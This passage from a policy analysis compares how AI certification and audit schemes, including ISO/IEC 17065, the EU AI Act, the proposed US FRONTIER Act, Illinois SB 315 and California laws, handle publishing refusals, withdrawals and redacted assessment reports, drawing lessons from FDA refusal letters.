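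Without such a clause, a certifier asked about a developer it refused can truthfully answer that the developer has no valid certificate. It would give the same answer about a developer that had never applied.

Withdrawals can get almost as little publicity. The certifier must correct its public information so that nothing suggests the product is still certified, but it can do this by deleting the directory entry. It does the same when a client gives up a certificate voluntarily, so a reader who notices that a company's entry is gone cannot tell why.

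The standard is stricter about what clients publish. A client that gives others copies of its certification documents must reproduce them in full, or as the scheme specifies. Example AI could not circulate its certificate without the entry recording that it had relaxed its cyberattack limit. After its certification is withdrawn, a client must also stop using advertising that mentions the certificate.

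### Refusals under the EU AI Act

Article 45 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies, organisations that assess certain high-risk AI systems, to inform the national authority that oversees them when they refuse, restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate. They must also tell the other notified bodies. They report approvals to the authority too, but tell other notified bodies about those only on request.

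| Event | ISO/IEC 17065 | Article 45 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Anyone can ask whether the certificate is valid; some schemes publish a directory | The authority hears of it; other notified bodies can ask |
| Refusal | Only the client hears of it, with reasons | The authority and other notified bodies hear of it |
| Suspension or withdrawal | The certifier stops listing the product as certified | The authority and other notified bodies hear of it |
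| Detailed findings | Confidential | Bodies assessing the same types of system share relevant information about negative results |

The European rule makes it hard for a provider to switch notified bodies unnoticed. Annex VII of the Act makes it harder by requiring the provider to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body.

Article 45 shows that legislators can have refusals shared with other assessors without making them public. A patient, for example, would not learn from it that a diagnostic tool had failed its first assessment. A separate article protects confidential information. Article 45 does not cover frontier models themselves.

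If certifiers share refusals with competing certifiers, a lenient one could use the notices to find clients, because a developer that has just failed is a potential client. To prevent this, a scheme could require any certifier that later approves the developer to explain in its report how it dealt with the earlier refusal. The second certifier might also give the first one's judgement too much weight. It could reduce that risk by running its own tests before reading the first certifier's reasons.

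### The FRONTIER Act's publication rules

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a very large developer would have 30 days after receiving an IVO's regular assessment report to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, whether the findings are good or bad. A finding that safeguards are inadequate amounts to a refusal, so the bill, unlike the ISO standards, would make refusals public. Failing to publish could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

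Suppose an IVO sends a critical report on 1 September 2029:

- The under secretary of commerce gets the full report the same day as the developer.
- By 15 September, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
- By 22 September, the IVO gives the developer its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
- By 1 October, the developer publishes the summary and redacted report. It also sends the under secretary a separate post-assessment report that includes the IVO's opinion.
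- By 1 March 2030, the IVO submits its next regular report.

The developer would not have to publish the opinion of 22 September. The public could therefore read in October that the safeguards were inadequate but not learn until the following spring whether the IVO thought the repairs would work. A developer with a good answer to the criticism would presumably publish the opinion anyway, so readers might infer from its absence that the developer had no good answer.

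A larger gap is that the duty to publish covers only regular reports, not the supplemental reports an IVO would use to withdraw a favourable finding. The favourable report could stay on the developer's website for months without a correction. A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 that suspended a certificate would at least have to stop listing the product as certified. Congress could close the gap by extending the 30-day rule to supplemental reports, or by requiring an immediate one-line notice that the finding has been withdrawn.

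The developer would also write the summary. The IVO's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate, but would not have to check the summary or the redacted version. The bill punishes material misstatements in the report that the developer sends to the under secretary after an assessment, but has no equivalent rule for the public summary. A prosecutor could still argue that a misleading text is not a summary of the findings.

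#### What a developer could redact

The public version of an IVO's report could leave out information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would have to describe and justify each kind of omission.

Suppose the full report says that attackers got past the safeguards against biological misuse in 9 of 50 attempts, and explains how. A narrow redaction would remove the method but leave the figures, while a broad one would remove the whole paragraph on the ground that it concerned a risk-prevention mechanism. Since the assessment is meant to judge such mechanisms, a developer could make that argument about most of the report.

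The under secretary, the US attorney general or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports could ask for a review of a redaction that seemed too broad. The under secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the original in private. The bill sets no deadline for the developer to restore the text, but the daily penalty would apply if the published version broke the rules.

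Journalists, customers and researchers could not demand a review themselves. They also could not obtain the redacted text through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies, because the bill exempts IVOs' reports and supporting materials held by the under secretary. Their best option might be to persuade a state attorney general to object. A state official would have less reason to protect an IVO's reputation than the under secretary who licensed it.

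The exemption has a reasonable purpose, since rival companies could otherwise look for trade secrets in the department's files. But it also means nobody outside government could check whether the redactions were fair. The bill could give readers some reassurance by requiring the IVO to state in the public version whether the developer had removed anything important, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did.

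Compliance audits of large developers would follow slightly different rules. The same 30-day limit would apply, and the under secretary would get an unredacted copy of anything the developer published with redactions. The attorney general would see only the redacted report. The section on these audits omits the words "only to the extent reasonably necessary" and has no procedure for disputing a redaction. The under secretary could write further rules on redactions, which might make up for some of these omissions.

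#### Emergency orders

The secretary of commerce would have to publish every final emergency order, subject to redactions, but not the provisional order that came before it. Congressional committees would get a copy of either kind within three days. The public might never hear of a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days. If the secretary rescinded a provisional order, they would have to publish the rescission, so the public might first learn of the order when it ended.

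Temporary secrecy makes sense if an announcement would point attackers to a weakness the developer had not yet fixed. That reason weakens once the order has lapsed. A duty to publish the order then, with any details that are still dangerous removed, would let the public judge whether the secretary was using the power well.

### Publication rules in Illinois and California

SB 315, as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of an audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

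The main difference from the federal bill is that the developer may apply the same redactions when the state's emergency management agency or attorney general asks for the report. The law sets up no procedure for reviewing the redactions. The attorney general could sue a developer for failing to publish a compliant document, but would have to decide whether to sue without seeing what the developer had removed. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

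SB 315 has stronger rules against misleading summaries than the bill does. It forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its implementation of or compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer whose summary reported full compliance when the auditor had found serious deviations would risk a civil penalty.

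The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law because it requires disclosure and lets the public, not the state, judge which models are good or bad. The comparison works less well for enforcement, because SB 315 doesn't let people sue over a misleading audit summary they relied on, as investors can when a company misleads them.

Neither SB 315 nor the federal bill sets a deadline for finishing a compliance audit. The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, so slow cooperation with the auditor would also delay publication. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 2027, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have done so. Once audits begin, readers will be able to use that list to identify companies that have published nothing.

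California's laws provide for more reporting on assessors than on developers. Under GovBuddy's text of SB 813, an IVO's yearly report to the state agency and the legislature covers its methods and any changes in its governance and funding, but doesn't have to include its findings about any developer. The first report will come at least 12 months after the state designates an IVO. The law refers to a "published version" of the documents but does not expressly require anyone to publish them.

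AB 1405 will create a public register of auditors, but each audit report will go to the company that commissioned it. CalMatters' account of the enacted law includes no requirement that either party publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report for at least ten years, so an investigator could still find it after an accident.

According to a California Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of AB 1405 would have let auditors reveal a client's confidential information only with written permission or in listed situations, such as a subpoena or an official inquiry. The enacted law leaves this clause out, so confidentiality will depend mainly on the audit contract and, for accountants, on their professional rules. A developer could agree to let its auditor publish or could insist on complete silence.

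| Scheme | What the public gets | What officials get | Who can dispute a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill), IVO assessments | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The full report | The under secretary, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance audits | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | An unredacted copy for the under secretary; a redacted one for the attorney general | No specific procedure |
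| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The redacted report | No specific procedure |
| California SB 813 (law) | No findings about developers | Yearly reports on the IVO itself | No specific procedure |
| California AB 1405 (law) | A register of auditors | No routine copy of audit reports | Does not apply |

### What a register of approvals leaves out

A list of successful applicants can reveal little. Suppose ten developers could apply for a voluntary certificate, and four are certified, two are refused and four never apply. The list would name the four certified developers, but readers couldn't tell from it which of the other six had been refused.

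A reader who sees four names on the register can work out that six developers have no certificate. To calculate the chance that any one of the six was refused, the reader also needs the number of refusals, perhaps from yearly statistics. If there were two, the chance is one in three.

The lack of information helps the refused developers and harms those that never applied. Suppose that 90% of refused developers and 20% of those that never applied have inadequate safeguards. A customer who cannot tell the groups apart should expect that (2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 6, or about 43%, of the six do. The refused developers then look about half as risky as they are, and the others look more than twice as risky as they are.

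A developer that never applied could say so, but one that was refused could falsely claim the same. The claim would be more convincing if certifiers confirmed, at the developer's request, that they had received no application from it. The four developers that never applied could then show that they had not been refused, and the two that were refused would stand out for lacking such a confirmation, even though nobody had published their refusals. Every certifier would have to take part, because otherwise a refused developer could present confirmations only from certifiers it had not approached.

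Publishing the names of all applicants would have much the same effect, because anyone could subtract the approved names from the list once the certifier had decided on every application. In such a small industry, statistics without names can also reveal who was refused. If a certifier is known to have only one client and reports one refusal, readers can tell which developer it refused.

The problem is smaller in a compulsory scheme, because developers cannot lawfully choose not to apply. If all ten developers had to be assessed and only four had published a favourable report after the deadline, the public would know that something was wrong with the other six, but not whether they had failed, were late or had broken the law.

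### Refusal letters from the Food and Drug Administration

Drug regulation offers some evidence of what companies disclose about their own failures. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies, which the company can correct before applying again. For many years the FDA generally kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients relied on what the companies chose to announce.

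FDA staff compared 61 of the agency's letters declining to approve new drugs, dated 2008 to 2013, with the companies' press releases (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors*, *The BMJ*). They divided each letter into separate statements about what was wrong with the application and looked for matching statements in the press releases.

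The press releases matched only 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. For 11 letters the company issued no press release, and for another 13 it issued one that matched none of the letter's statements. The FDA called for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and companies mentioned this in 19 cases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among people who had taken the drug, and only one press release mentioned this.

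The 14% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because a short press release cannot repeat every minor fault in a long letter. Leaving out deaths and clinical trials is harder to excuse, and it suggests that a developer's summary of an AI assessment could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the most important finding. The FRONTIER Act and SB 315 reduce this risk by requiring the redacted report as well, but many readers will look only at the summary, so it would be better to require the assessor to write it.

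The FDA changed its practice in 2025. In July it released more than 200 letters about products it later approved. In September it released 89 more, including letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and said it would publish new letters promptly after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before releasing the letters.

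The FDA can publish reasons for a refusal without publishing a company's whole file. The European Medicines Agency must publish its refusals with reasons and disclose when a company withdraws an application. But explaining why an AI safeguard failed might help someone cause harm, which is rarely true of explaining why a clinical trial was too small. Drug companies also have to apply if they want to sell their products, so their behaviour cannot show whether publication would discourage applicants in a voluntary scheme.

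### Arguments for and against publishing refusals

The strongest reason to publish refusals is that people outside the developer bear much of the risk. A company that uses a model to run a hospital's records can ask the developer for its audit report as a condition of sale. The hospital's patients have no such bargaining power, and neither do people who might suffer from a cyberattack carried out with the model. Publication also pressures developers to fix problems, which matters under the FRONTIER Act because the Act attaches no penalty to a bad finding.

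Readers can also learn about certifiers from their refusals. If one certifier has refused 3 of 12 applicants and another has approved all 12, the second may have safer clients or lower standards. A regulator could repeat some of the second certifier's assessments to find out which. Published refusals would also make opinion shopping easier to spot, since readers could see that another certifier had refused a newly certified developer two months earlier.

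Security is a good reason to withhold details, but seldom to withhold the outcome. Software companies often fix a security flaw before publishing how it worked. A certifier could similarly announce that a model's safeguards against cyberattacks had failed, and publish how they were defeated after the developer fixed them. Even that announcement could be risky if it helped attackers choose which of several models to target. For a model already in use, a scheme could allow a short delay in announcing the outcome if the regulator agreed that the danger was real.

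Publication may also need an exception for trade secrets. A competitor could benefit from knowing the order in which a developer's filters examine a request, or the data used to train the filters, but would rarely benefit from knowing how many times testers got past them. If a developer could call any unflattering number a trade secret, the exception would defeat the purpose of publication.

Premature damage to a company's reputation is harder to avoid, because some refusals are wrong. In the worked example on appeals, 8 of the 26 refused developers (31%) were safe. If the certifier announced every refusal immediately, it would name these 8 too, and customers that left them might not come back after a correction.

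Announcing a refusal without giving a reason can also mislead people, even when the refusal was justified. One developer may have failed because its safeguards did not work, and another because it could not find a year's worth of meeting records. Publishing a short reason lets readers tell the two apart, which can protect the second developer.

### The effect on willingness to apply

In a voluntary scheme, a developer that is unsure of passing may not apply if it knows a refusal will be made public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate is worth $10 million to a developer and the assessment costs $1 million. If refusals stay private, applying is worthwhile when the developer thinks it has more than a 10% chance of passing.

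If a published refusal also costs the developer $10 million in lost business, the condition becomes 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 1, and *p* has to be above 55%. Publication discourages weak applicants, which reduces the number of unsafe developers that a certifier might pass by mistake. But it also discourages safe developers that are uncertain about a new test.

The effect could cancel the benefit of publication. In the register example, suppose the six applicants put their chances of passing at 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 40% and 30%, and the certifier refused the last two. If the certifier had announced beforehand that it would publish refusals, those two would not have applied. The register would still list the same four names, with no refusals to publish. The public would know no more about the two weak developers than before, and those developers would not have received a list of faults to repair.

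A confidential trial assessment could persuade some of these developers to apply by letting them find and correct problems before the formal assessment. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 forbids a certifier to turn a preliminary visit into a rehearsal, so the certifier would have to be careful if it ran the trial itself, but a different firm could do it. Customers and insurers could also make the certificate more valuable. If it were worth $30 million instead of $10 million, a developer facing a published refusal would apply if its chance of being certified were above 27.5%.

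If assessment is compulsory, a developer cannot avoid bad publicity by choosing not to apply. It could still give its assessor as little access as the law allows, or settle disputed points by telephone so that fewer appear in writing. The FRONTIER Act would help against the first tactic by requiring IVOs to describe any limits on their access.

### Who should hear first

A scheme could tell regulators and other certifiers about a refusal immediately, and the public only after an appeal. In the earlier appeals example, an average of 18.2 refusals stood after the appeals, of which 2 were wrong. Waiting for the appeals would reduce the share of publicly named developers that had been wrongly refused from 31% to 11%.

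The delay does little harm if the model is not yet on sale and the refusal prevents its release. It is more dangerous if customers already use the model, because they would keep relying on it for weeks without knowing that a certifier had found its safeguards inadequate. They should be told of the refusal at once, with a clear note that the developer has appealed. The same applies to a model the developer uses internally if the danger could reach people outside the company.

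The table sets out one way to combine these rules.

| Event | Regulator and other certifiers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Application | At once | With the decision |
| Approval | At once | At once |
| Refusal before the model's release | At once | After the appeal, or when the time to appeal runs out |
| Refusal, suspension or withdrawal for a model in use | At once | At once, marked "under appeal" where that is true |
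| Developer abandons its application | At once, with the findings so far | After 30 days, with a short explanation from both sides |
| Full report | At once, but only to the regulator | Redacted version within 30 days; details of a weakness after its repair |

The rule on abandoned applications is needed because a developer that expects to fail could otherwise withdraw the day before the decision, leaving no refusal to publish. The rule would sometimes embarrass a company that withdrew for an ordinary reason, such as cancelling the model, and the short explanation is meant to protect that company.

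The rule on repairs needs a time limit, since a developer could otherwise keep a weakness secret forever by never fixing it. After perhaps 90 days, the regulator could decide whether to extend the delay. It might do so if the weakness had no known fix and publishing it would help attackers, but the public would still know that the certifier had refused the certificate and the general area in which the model had failed.
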